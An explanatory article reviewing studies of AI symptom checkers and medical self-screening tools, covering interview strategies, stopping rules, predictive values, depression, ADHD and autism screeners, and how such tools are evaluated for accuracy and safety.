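The fixed and flexible medical-school questions together reached 77.5%, and the freely chosen ones 72.1%. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.235), but this is only weak evidence that the two approaches are equally good. The comparison seems to use the 517 conversations that clinicians rated. If those were spread evenly over the five versions, each side had about 200 people, and the true difference could plausibly range from 3 points in favour of the free questions to 14 points in favour of the medical-school ones. The safest conclusion is that letting the model choose its own questions brought no visible benefit.

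Results from a second group of participants support the same conclusion. Before the Fitbit study, 1,509 people from a general survey panel all answered the same set of written questions about a recent illness. Gemini's list, based only on those answers, included the correct diagnosis for 77.7% of the panel members, compared with 72.6% of the 1,228 Fitbit users who reported a diagnosis. The panel members already knew their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which probably made their descriptions more useful.

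One conversation that clinicians rated as poor resembles Ali's guess about the person who is tired all the time. The user typed "Fatigue", and the agent asked, in four bullet points, how long it had lasted, how constant and severe it was, and what other symptoms there were. The user answered "Headache", and the agent asked five more questions, all about the headache. The user went back to the fatigue, which had lasted about a year, and the agent closed with a general list of causes and advice to sleep well, eat well and exercise. The person had Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The agent's list included thyroid disorders, along with anaemia, diabetes, stress and many other causes. This was probably the user-led version, because the versions that had to interview users could not ask this many questions at once.

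In a better conversation, the person reported an urgent need to urinate, pain low in the abdomen and cloudy urine. Over four short rounds of questions, the agent established when the symptoms began, how bad they were and that there was no fever, and it listed a urinary tract infection first. The fourth item on its list, an ovarian cyst, begins with "If you are female", which shows that the agent never established the person's sex. Sex matters for lower abdominal pain because a woman could be pregnant.

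### How far to trust the SymptomAI results

Only 1,228 people, about 9% of those who completed a conversation, reported a usable diagnosis. Nobody checked these diagnoses against medical records, and some people may have misunderstood or misremembered what they were told. Like K Health's follow-up figures, the reported diagnoses leave out anyone who never saw a professional. Some participants already had their diagnosis before the conversation, and others may have shown the agent's list to their doctor. Either would raise the agreement between the agent's list and the reported diagnosis.

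The study also compared SymptomAI with doctors. Three family physicians rotated roles. For each of the 517 transcripts, two of them each listed five diagnoses, and the third ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written them. Breda and Sunshine (2026) report in *SymptomAI*, Google's summary for general readers, that the agent's list ranked first in 53.3% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. It was also significantly more likely to contain the reported diagnosis.

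But the doctors could not question the patient or look anything up. A doctor who suspects appendicitis would normally ask about it, but these doctors had to rely on the questions Gemini had asked. Breda and colleagues believe this matters little, because the agent kept its lead in the conversations that the raters judged to contain enough information. However, Gemini chose the questions in those conversations too. The result is good evidence that the model reads a transcript at least as well as a family doctor does, but not much evidence about which of them would conduct the better interview.

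Breda and colleagues later gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, which were only slightly more accurate. This fits the idea that the information in the transcripts, or the quality of the reported diagnoses, limited the score more than the model's reasoning did. They couldn't test whether a newer model would have asked better questions.

Accuracy was also lower with real users. Gemini's top five diagnoses included the correct one for 91.5% of a set of short vignettes written to test symptom checkers, compared with 72.6% for Fitbit users. Breda and colleagues also cite a trial in which chatbots were about 95% accurate when they read the cases directly and about 35% accurate when lay people described them. Top-five accuracy doesn't show whether the interviewing versions were safer as well as more accurate.

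### Asking at all or asking well

In both studies, asking questions improved accuracy far more than choosing them carefully. Work on training models to plan their questions gives a similar estimate of how much careful choice can add. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for the information gain of its questions in the game Twenty Questions. They calculated the reward using a larger model's estimates of how likely each answer was for each possible target, rather than the small model's own. The larger model was GPT-5. They then trained a version on lists of 50 diseases in each of three specialties and tested it on MediQ, where it asked five questions of a patient played by GPT-5. A separate copy of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

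| MediQ cases | Untrained questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases not in the training list (95 cases) | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Specialties not in the training (92 cases) | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The gains amount to four patients in one group and five in the other, and with samples this small, chance could explain either. They are also close to MedClarify's 5.7 points, and the questioner that produced them didn't have to calculate anything while the patient waited.

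Choosing each question by calculation during the conversation can be very slow. BED-LLM, a 2025 method, picks each question by expected information gain, as MedClarify does, using the language model's own estimates of how likely each answer is. When Kriz and colleagues ran it on Twenty Questions, it did only modestly better than the same model reasoning on its own, and in some categories it did worse than the model without any reasoning. One game took about 40 minutes, compared with 39 seconds for their trained model.

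Training can also make a model's questions worse. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of 100 mammals and then tested it on animals in general, it did worse on the non-mammals than a model without this training. "Is it a mammal?" earns no reward on a list of mammals, so training did not encourage the model to ask it. A medical questioner trained on common diseases could similarly learn to skip the question that would reveal a rare one. However, rewarding the information gained over two questions instead of one taught a model to ask an opening question that is uninformative on its own but makes the next one useful. A program that looks only one step ahead can't do this with the two chest pain questions.

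None of these scores accounts for whether the person can answer. MedClarify asked the man with chest pain whether his pulse was equally strong in both arms, which few people could check reliably at home. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes an approach called ALFA, which trains models to prefer questions that are clear, answerable and relevant to the diagnosis, and that don't favour one diagnosis from the start.

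Marozzo and Liò report that, in the original MediQ study, simply telling language models to ask questions could lower their accuracy. In the test of MedClarify, however, plain questions raised accuracy on MediQ cases by 15 points. A likely reason is that Wong and colleagues hid almost all of each case at the start, whereas the original MediQ cases open with more detail. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this detail is enough for a mid-sized model to get 60–70% right without asking a question. When the opening description is already good, further questions can add little, and a model that handles the answers badly may abandon a correct diagnosis. People who type one sentence into a phone are closer to the cases with almost everything hidden.

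### Settling on one diagnosis too early

DIPSY is a harder test of the idea that any questions will do, because all of its models asked questions and some still did very badly. Shin and colleagues had five models interview 345 simulated patients, covering 23 psychiatric disorders, for up to 20 rounds each. After every answer, the model listed the disorders it was still considering, and the researchers compared its list with a reference list of the disorders that the answers so far hadn't ruled out. The table gives the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patients.

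| Model | Correct diagnosis | Rounds | Share of possible disorders it listed | Share of its list that was possible | Question score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 8.4 | 59% | 72% | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 15.1 | 65% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 7.3 | 62% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 11.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 19.4 | 48% | 61% | 0.24 |

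Llama asked the most questions and had the lowest accuracy. It also had the lowest question score, which counts how often a question targeted something still unknown and useful. MedClarify mostly ran on Llama, so a scoring program had plenty of room to help. The three strongest models had similar accuracy, although GPT 5.4 took about twice as many rounds as Gemini. The weaker models probably also know less psychiatry, so the table can't separate the effects of poor questions and poor knowledge.

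Most of the models dropped disorders that were still possible. Claude listed only 59% of them on average. It still had the highest accuracy, but each of these patients has one textbook disorder, so an early guess is more likely to be right than it would be in a clinic.

In 30% of Llama's interviews and 19% of Qwen's, the model gathered enough evidence to support its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. These mistakes are more worrying because they look well founded. Psychiatric disorders share many symptoms, so a model can confirm every criterion for major depression in a person with bipolar disorder if it never asks about periods of unusually high energy. A reviewer who checked only whether the evidence fitted the diagnosis would find such an interview thorough.

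Some designs make the model look for evidence against its leading explanation. Marozzo and Liò built a program that identifies a finding that would weaken this explanation, then asks about it. If a user suggests a cause, the program treats it as one more candidate to test. Otherwise, someone who types "I think I've pulled a muscle" could steer the whole interview, because language models tend to go along with what users believe. They tested the program on 303 forum threads about mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults, so it hasn't been shown to work for patients. Marozzo and Liò also describe an earlier medical system in which one role, called Dr. Challenger, proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

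DIPSY doesn't measure how models handle safety. A model gets credit for a short interview even if it hasn't asked about suicidal thoughts, whereas the CAT-DI always includes a question about suicide.

### Knowing how much is missing

Huang and colleagues studied how models decide when to stop asking questions, using puzzles where they could count exactly how many facts were missing. Suppose a model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills is enough if the animal is a shark, but if it is a penguin, the model also has to ask about eggs and feathers. A model that stops after one question will sometimes be right, which makes it look more competent than it is.

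The researchers built 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they guessed too few facts about four times as often as too many. No model named the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of the problems with two missing, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

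A poor first question did less harm than expected. For 12 of 14 models, when the first question failed to draw out useful information but the second succeeded, the share of interviews that gathered enough information was within five percentage points of the share for interviews that started well. As the number of missing facts rose, success depended more on how long a model kept asking. This supports making the model conduct a full interview, as SymptomAI did.

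Order did matter in the medical problems, which Huang and colleagues built from decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. With pelvic pain, for example, whether the pain is new or long-standing determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the right order answered more accurately, even compared with models that had collected the same facts in the wrong order. Using the answers is also a separate skill. When several models read the same finished game of Twenty Questions, the stronger ones identified the target more often. These problems are much neater than a conversation with a patient, and Huang and colleagues say that their medical set doesn't establish that a model is ready for clinical use.

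*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a medical test called EviMed. The ten models it tested performed differently when they had to collect the evidence themselves than when they received it all at once, and strong reasoning did not guarantee that a model gathered evidence well. The paper proposes a method called REFINE, in which a second component checks the provisional diagnosis, identifies missing evidence and writes further questions to obtain it.

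Models can also wait too long. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), findings arrive one at a time and the model decides only whether to wait or to submit a diagnosis. The nine models often failed to submit in time even when they had enough evidence and were confident in the correct answer. Waiting takes no effort there, whereas in the puzzles the model has to work out another question, which may be why the two studies found opposite faults. A program that checked the cited evidence before accepting a diagnosis raised accuracy by 12 to 51 points across five models. Such a check mainly holds answers back, so hasty diagnoses were probably common as well.

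## Stopping, setting cut-offs and stating the result

Every adaptive questionnaire needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to ask a fixed number of questions, as SmartTriage does after its scripted questions. People can see how long the questionnaire will take, but the number will be too high for some and too low for others. A study of adaptive tests, *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses*, cites evidence that a fixed length gives less accurate scores to people whose level is far from the average difficulty of the question bank.

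### Precision, probability and emergencies

The CAT-DI depression test stops once it reaches a target precision, so its length varies from person to person. This rule alone can keep a few people answering for a very long time, so most tests also set a maximum number of questions. The children's tests in PROMIS, a large American set of health questionnaires, typically stop when the standard error falls below 0.40 or after 12 questions. According to *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare* (PROMs are questionnaires in which patients report on their own health), healthy people often have to answer the maximum number. The questions mostly cover the range from average to severely ill, so they give little information about someone who is well.

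That is a waste if the tool only has to place a person above or below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the current estimate is −1, with a standard error of 0.5. The estimate is four standard errors below the cut-off, so more questions are very unlikely to change the result, even though the test hasn't reached its target precision.

Tools that distinguish between conditions often stop when one condition becomes probable enough. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a program that must ask a minimum number of questions and names a disease only once that disease's probability passes a threshold. If none has passed it by the maximum number of questions, the program gives no diagnosis. A higher threshold means fewer wrong diagnoses but leaves more people without a diagnosis.

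Stopping at a probability cut-off only works if the probabilities are right. *MoBayes* calculates them with Bayes' rule, but many language-model tools use the model's own confidence rating. In the baseline version of *MeDxAgent* (2026), the interview ends when the model reports at least 95% confidence. *Value of Information* (2026) includes a similar method, in which the model rates its confidence from 1 to 100 and anything above 80 stands for "very strong evidence". A rating of 95 on that scale doesn't mean that the model is right 95% of the time. To find out how often it is right, a team has to collect a few hundred cases with ratings around 95 and count the correct diagnoses.

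*CLIMB* (2026), a test of interviews with patients who may have several conditions at once, shows that a model's stopping point moves easily. Four open models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions in one setup, but after 17 to 20 when they saw a question counter after each answer. Making them continue past their natural stopping point didn't improve their lists of diagnoses. For patients with a single condition, the share of lists that were exactly right fell from 25% after three questions to 15% at the maximum. When the models stopped, 18% of the correct diagnoses they had found earlier were missing from their lists.

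A probability threshold has a more dangerous weakness, because it can end the interview before the tool asks about an unlikely but serious illness. If the hypothetical patient with chest pain says that the spot hurts when pressed, the probability of a muscular cause rises to 94.9%. With a threshold of 90%, the interview ends there, and the tool never asks about sweating and breathlessness. A "yes" to that question would have raised the probability of a heart attack from 0.3% to about 4%.

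The alternative is to stop only once the tool has ruled out a list of named emergencies. For each complaint, the team lists the emergencies that could cause it and sets the highest probability it will accept for each, weighing missed cases against needless visits as in the chest pain example. Suppose the limit for a heart attack is 0.2%. The same patient's probability is still above the limit after the first answer, so the tool has to ask about sweating and breathlessness. A "no" lowers the probability to 0.14%, and the interview can end.

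A patient who answers "no" to both questions is harder to clear, because pain that doesn't get worse with pressure is less likely to be muscular. The probability of a heart attack is still 1.9%. Getting it below 0.2% would take three more "no" answers to questions as informative as the one about sweating and breathlessness, and independent of it. There may not be three such questions, since doctors usually need a heart tracing and a blood test to exclude a heart attack. The rule therefore has to refer many people who turn out to be fine. It also doesn't protect against an emergency that the team left off the list, or against a wrong "no". Published tests of this rule are hard to find. Infermedica's triage mode uses half of the rule, ending the interview as soon as the answers suggest an emergency.

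### What a positive result means

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of them have the condition. The test flags 45 of the 50 people who have it, and also 95 (10%) of the 950 who don't. Of the 140 people flagged, 45 (32%) have the condition. The table shows how the same test performs in groups where the condition is rarer or more common.

| Share who have the condition | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Flagged people who have it | Cleared people who have it |
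|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

With $p$ as the share of people who have the condition, the general formula is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

The last column shows that a negative result is very reliable when the condition is rare, but in a clinic where half the patients have it, one in ten of those cleared is ill. A positive result is less reliable when the condition is rare, so a company that validates its test in a specialist clinic and then puts it online will quote a positive predictive value that is far too high for its users.

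### Depression scores and interviews

Data from the PHQ-9 depression form show the effect in practice. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people had filled in the form and also had a diagnostic interview within two weeks. On the form, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interviews.

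The form's known accuracy predicts almost exactly this gap. A pooled analysis cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* puts both its sensitivity and its specificity at 85% for a cut-off of 10. If 12.1% of people are depressed, the form flags 23.5% of everyone tested, and 44% of those flagged are depressed. If 5% are depressed, 23% of those flagged are. Thombs, Kwakkenbos and colleagues similarly report in *Addressing overestimation of the prevalence of depression based on self-report screening questionnaires* that in many medical settings fewer than three in ten people with a positive screen have major depression.

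The PHQ-9 is still a reasonable screening form. Screening cut-offs are deliberately set low to miss few depressed people, and an interview is meant to follow. The mistake is to skip the interview and treat the score as a diagnosis, which researchers do too. Levis and colleagues cite a check of 19 studies presented in their titles as measuring the prevalence of depression, which found that 89% had used only a screening questionnaire.

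A higher cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A cut-off of 14 matched the interviews most closely overall, but for any single new study the expected error ranged from about 14 percentage points too low to 15 too high. Matching totals mean only that the form missed as many depressed people as it wrongly flagged people without depression.

### Choosing a cut-off

Most studies of depression forms pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. When 5% of people are depressed, one percentage point of sensitivity represents 0.5 people in every 1,000, and one point of specificity represents 9.5. The index weights the two points equally, so one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. When half the people are depressed, one missed case counts only as much as one false alarm. A team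 that would weigh these errors differently should choose its cut-off some other way.

The cut-off that performs best in a small study does so partly by chance, as does the best set of questions. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 accuracy studies with a median of 194 participants, only about 20 of them depressed. With 20 cases, one person's result changes the sensitivity by five percentage points. Three quarters of the studies found a "best" cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new one.

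To measure the effect, the researchers drew thousands of simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people from a pool of 44,503. The best cut-off varied between samples, and the studies overstated the form's sensitivity, though larger studies did so by less. In earlier work of the same kind on a form for depression after childbirth, the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100, and these samples overstated sensitivity by an average of seven percentage points. In samples of 1,000, the best cut-off ranged from 8 to 13 and the average overstatement was one percentage point.

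The best cut-off also depends on the diagnostic interview it is compared with. For the PHQ-9, it is 10 against interviews by experienced diagnosticians, but 8 against fully scripted interviews that people without clinical training can carry out. Anyone adopting a new cut-off should therefore check what it was compared with, and confirm it on people whose data weren't used to choose it.

### People who go looking for a test

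ADHD is more common among people who search for "ADHD test" than among adults in general, because most people with no symptoms never search. It is usually less common among them than among a specialist clinic's patients, because no doctor has examined them and decided that a referral makes sense.

*How many suspected adult ADHD cases actually receive the diagnosis?* cites a survey in which 25% of US adults suspected that they had undiagnosed ADHD. If 5% of adults had undiagnosed ADHD and all of them suspected it, only a fifth of the people with the suspicion would be right. In one 2025 survey, *Increased risk of provisional premenstrual dysphoric disorder*, 27.8% of the participants who considered themselves to have ADHD said that a clinician had diagnosed it. Some of the others may have it too, so the 27.8% isn't directly comparable with the one-fifth estimate.

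Test-takers without the condition also differ from the healthy volunteers used in many accuracy studies, because something made them look for a test. According to *Are We Measuring ADHD or Anxiety?*, adults who refer themselves for an ADHD assessment without a childhood diagnosis tend to be more anxious and less impaired. Anxiety makes it hard to concentrate, so a form that asks about concentration will flag many of these people. Specificity is therefore likely to fall, as it did when the CAT-DI was used to distinguish depressed people from those who had recovered.

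The usual ADHD self-test is the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale (ASRS), which has a full version with 18 questions and a short one with six. Its published accuracy varies widely. *Impaired health-related quality of life, and depressive symptoms* cites a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 69% and a positive predictive value of 48%. Together, these figures imply that about a quarter of the people tested had ADHD. If only 5% had it, the predictive value would be 14%. But the 2025 survey cites population studies with a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 69%, which would give a predictive value of 88% if 5% of test-takers had ADHD.

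The lower specificity is probably the better guide for an online test. According to *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD* (2026), self-rating scales are poor at distinguishing ADHD from other psychiatric conditions, which are relatively uncommon in a general population. *Psychometric properties of ADHD screening and diagnostic tools* (2026) found a substantial risk of false positives on the six-question ASRS among patients with severe substance use disorders, most of whom also had another psychiatric disorder. Of the instruments it tested, only a diagnostic interview called DIVA-5 had both good sensitivity and good specificity.

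*Review of the psychometric properties and measurement invariance* (2026) reports that 18.8% of a sample of 448 employees in Puerto Rico scored as high risk on the six questions, while 3.3% reported an ADHD diagnosis. The difference includes both undiagnosed cases and false alarms, in unknown proportions.

There is much less evidence on autism self-tests for adults. The AQ-10, a ten-question form, is the only autism screener that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends for adults in clinics. *Bingeing as an ADHD-related strategy* (2025), a study of people with eating disorders, cites a specificity of 28% for it in acute settings, so it flags 72% of the people there who aren't autistic. It can also miss autistic people. *Neurodiversity in Custody* (2025) reports that when the London police tried it on people they had arrested, it flagged only three of the six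 who already had an autism diagnosis. Two of the three flagged were men who also had an ADHD diagnosis. Six people are too few to estimate sensitivity, and neither study covers people who take the form on a website.

A positive result from a clinical instrument is also less reliable when the condition is rare among those tested. The review *Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder* found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 75% for the ADOS observation session. Someone who tests positive has a 77% chance of being autistic if half of those tested are autistic, and a 38% chance if 15% are. An online form that beats the ADOS by a wide margin deserves the same suspicion as the seven-question autism tree.

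### Declining to answer

A program can make positive and negative results more reliable by giving no result in unclear cases. It uses two cut-offs instead of one. Scores above the upper cut-off are positive, scores below the lower one are negative, and those in between are "indeterminate". Moving the cut-offs further apart makes the positive and negative results more accurate but leaves more people without a result.

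The best-documented example is Canvas Dx, an aid for diagnosing autism in children from 18 months to six years old. It comes from Cognoa, whose parent questionnaire did much worse on new children than in cross-validation. Canvas Dx isn't a self-diagnosis tool, because a clinician has to prescribe it and answer some of the questions. Parents complete a short questionnaire and upload two home videos, which trained analysts score. An algorithm then combines all the answers with the video scores.

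In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children whose parents or doctors were worried about their development. Several of the researchers worked for Cognoa. The team had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the positive predictive value should be above 65% and the negative predictive value above 85%, and had set the cut-offs to meet these targets.

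| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |

Only 135 children, or 31.8%, got a result. The positive results were right 80.8% of the time and the negative results 98.3% of the time. All 15 children with a false positive had some other developmental or behavioural condition.

Megerian and colleagues write that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. No real version of the device could score that badly on both, because the calculation counts every indeterminate child as an error. Calling all 290 of these children negative would give a sensitivity of 51.6% but a specificity of 95%, and calling them all positive would give a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of 18.5%. The two low figures are still useful as the shares of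 all autistic and all non-autistic children who got a correct answer.

In later studies, the device gave results to many more children. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of the first 254 prescriptions after the device went on sale. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports on its use with 28 children at a specialist clinic.

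| Study | Autistic | Given a result | Positive results that were right | Negative results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (425 children) | 29% | 32% | 63 of 78 | 56 of 57 |
| First prescriptions (254) | 55% | 63% | 110 of 119 | 40 of 41 |
| Specialist clinic (28) | 68% | 79% | 16 of 17 | 4 of 5 |

Part of the increase comes from new cut-offs, which Cognoa introduced in 2023 to give more children a result, according to Sollis and colleagues. The proportion of autistic children among those who got a result also rose, from 47% in the trial to 69% in the first prescriptions. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the device would have a positive predictive value of 91% in a group that is 69% autistic, close to the observed 92%. So its positive results became more reliable mainly because more of the children were autistic. The reference diagnoses were also weaker than in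 the trial, because the specialists judged the first-prescription children from the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used.

In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) report that the device, used in primary care, gave a result for 52.5% of 80 children, and that every result matched the final diagnosis. However, the clinicians saw its result before making the diagnosis, so the agreement is weak evidence of the device's accuracy.

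The cut-offs may change again. A clearance from the FDA (2025) allows Cognoa to adjust them and retrain the algorithm under a plan agreed in advance, without a new application each time. The figures for one version may therefore not apply to the next, so a buyer needs to know which version a study tested.

Declining to give a result protects people only if they know what that means. In the trial, 20% of the children with an indeterminate result were autistic and 91% had at least one developmental or behavioural disorder, so a parent who read "no result" as "nothing found" would usually be wrong. The 2025 clearance changed the label from "No Result" to "Indeterminate", which is at least harder to mistake for an all-clear.

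### Probability, label or advice

A tool can express the same finding as a probability ("32%"), a label ("positive", "high risk") or advice ("see your doctor this week"). A probability carries the most information, but people find it hard to use. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems like the base-rate example above. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when they used counts of people. "Of 100 people with this result, about 32 have the condition" is therefore better than "your probability is 32%". It also makes it easier to see that about 68 of the 100 don't have the condition.

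Verbal risk labels are easy to misread. In a British experiment from 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues told some patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of a medicine, which under European guidelines means that it affects 1% to 10% of users. These patients put the chance at 34% on average, compared with 8% among patients who saw a percentage instead. The experiment is old and did not use a symptom checker, but "likely", "possible" and "high risk" are at least as open to interpretation.

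The same label can also mean a different likelihood when the users change. Canvas Dx sorts its indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. Resnik and colleagues report that 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these groups were autistic in the data that Cognoa used to set them. Among the first 254 prescriptions, the shares were 12.5%, 33% and 56%. The groups are small (16 to 46 children), but an increase is expected because autism was about twice as common among the prescriptions as in Cognoa's data.

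Advice spares people from working out what to do from probabilities, and it should come first when a heart attack is possible. But it doesn't show how the tool reached it. "See a doctor within 24 hours" can mean that a serious illness is likely, or that it is unlikely but too dangerous to ignore, and a person who doesn't know which can't judge what to do if no appointment is free. It would help to add a sentence such as "This is probably a strained muscle, but about 4 in 100 people with these answers are having a heart attack, so go to hospital now."

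A tool can print such numbers only if somebody has measured them among its own users. This requires giving a proper diagnostic assessment to a random sample of the people who complete it, including those who screen negative. Until then, a screening form can honestly give the score, a warning that many people with this score don't have the condition, and the name of the assessment that would settle the question.

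## Testing accuracy and safety before release

A company needs evidence that its tool is safe before releasing it, but at that stage it can't measure how the tool performs among its own users. Nearly all of this early evidence comes from testing the tool on cases for which someone has already decided the right answer.

### Where the cases come from

Most often, researchers write vignettes describing patients, type each one into the tool and compare the result with the right answer. This is cheap, puts nobody at risk and lets them test every tool on the same cases, including emergencies that are too rare to wait for. But whoever writes a vignette knows the diagnosis and lists the facts that matter, which a patient can't do. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, add that some sets include cases nobody would look up, such as recurring mouth ulcers, which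 people recognise after the first time. Tools also ask about things the vignette doesn't mention. Clinicians tend to answer these questions using their medical judgement, while lay people guess or ignore them, so the tool may give the two groups different advice.

Simulated conversations, like those used to test MedClarify, show whether a tool asks about a danger sign, whereas a typed-in vignette already includes it. But simulated patients give tidier answers than real people do.

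Records of past patients contain real and often ambiguous complaints, but they have gaps and may not include a reliable answer to test against. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of care. The best were right on 72.1% of 233 invented cases, but on 10,000 real ones they agreed with an existing triage algorithm only 56.1% of the time. When a model and the algorithm disagreed, either could have been wrong. Bontrup found the models more useful for deciding only whether a case was an emergency. Given only basic personal details, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about danger signs, the best one could decide this for about half of users at a 5% error margin, which might shorten their interviews.

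Tools can also be tested on real patients who enter their own symptoms while waiting to see a doctor. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* did this with 37 people in an emergency department and compared each tool's advice with the judgement of three physicians. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians most often, in 76% of cases, but gave unsafe advice in 22%. Ada agreed in 62% and gave unsafe advice in 14%. The difference in unsafe advice was eight patients against five, which could easily be chance. Everyone in the sample had already decided to go to hospital, so the test couldn't show how the tools treat people who would be right to stay at home.

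None of these designs shows whether people follow the advice, which takes a study with users.

### Who decides the right answer

A tool's measured error rate is only as reliable as the answers it is compared with. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), found that most studies got these answers from a panel of two or more physicians, but some relied on a single triage nurse, and in others the researchers set the answers themselves.

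Panels are better, but their members still disagree. The health technology company Verily asked physicians to rate 772 invented cases as urgent, non-urgent or suitable for self-care, with five assigned to each case and none able to see the others' ratings or the output of Verily's tool. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave each case its most common rating, or the more urgent one if there was a tie. Their figures imply that all five physicians agreed on 312 of the 406 urgent cases (77%), 92 of the 305 non-urgent ones (30%) and 5 of the 59 self-care ones (8%). So when a tool sends a self-care case to a doctor, some of the physicians on the panel would probably have done the same.

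### SCARF as a checklist

Kopka and Feufel combined earlier work on these problems into the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). A team using it should do the following.

1. Define the decision the tool supports and the people who will use it, then draw the cases from real patients, with common complaints and levels of urgency in realistic proportions.
2. Fix the right answers before testing. Two panels of physicians rate the cases separately and then discuss them until they agree. The team also decides how to classify each tool's advice, since "go to an urgent care clinic" could count as an emergency or not.
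3. Try the cases on a few tools, remove those that don't separate good tools from poor ones, and keep at least 45.
4. Have at least two people enter every case, following written rules and choosing "not sure" whenever the vignette doesn't give the answer. The advice that most of them receive counts as the tool's result.
5. Sort the advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Report accuracy overall and for each level, how often the advice was safe, how far the tool leans towards overtriage, how many cases it could handle, and how often the people entering the cases got the same result.
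6. Improve the tool and test it again, or go on to a study with users and then a clinical trial.

Few published tests meet all of these points, and a buyer can use the list to find the gaps. Some steps need care. Step 3, for example, removes any case that tools with high overall scores get wrong at least as often as other tools do. Suppose an emergency has unusual symptoms, and the only tool that catches it sends nearly everybody to hospital. That tool does badly on the other cases, so step 3 would remove the emergency from the test.

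The majority vote in step 4 can also hide a dangerous result. In Kopka and Feufel's example, two people are told to seek emergency care and a third to look after themselves, and the team records "emergency". If users' answers vary in the same way, a third of them would stay at home. Reporting the worst result beside the majority one would be safer. A team that keeps improving its tool against the same 45 cases also risks overfitting, so the final test needs new cases.

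### Results up to 2025

In 2015, Semigran and colleagues typed 45 vignettes into 23 symptom checkers, in a study that most later ones copied. A third of the cases were emergencies, a third needed a doctor less urgently and a third needed only self-care. The tools gave the right triage advice 57% of the time on average, and individual tools ranged from 33% to 78%. They did better on emergencies (80%) than on non-urgent cases (55%).

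*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed that study and nine others. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases and gave the right triage advice in 49% to 90%. The mix of cases explains much of this spread. WebMD's symptom checker put the right diagnosis first in 53% of Australian vignettes, but in only 3% of emergency patients with hepatitis C, which usually takes a blood test to diagnose.

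The 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues covers 19 studies of triage and, unlike most single studies, also reports how well people do without any tool. Symptom checkers gave the right advice in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, LLMs in 57.8% to 76.0%, and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. Results also varied for the same product, with Symptomate scoring 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. All but two of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because they used clear-cut invented cases.

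The averages for each level of urgency are more informative than the overall ranges.

| Right advice | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency care | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
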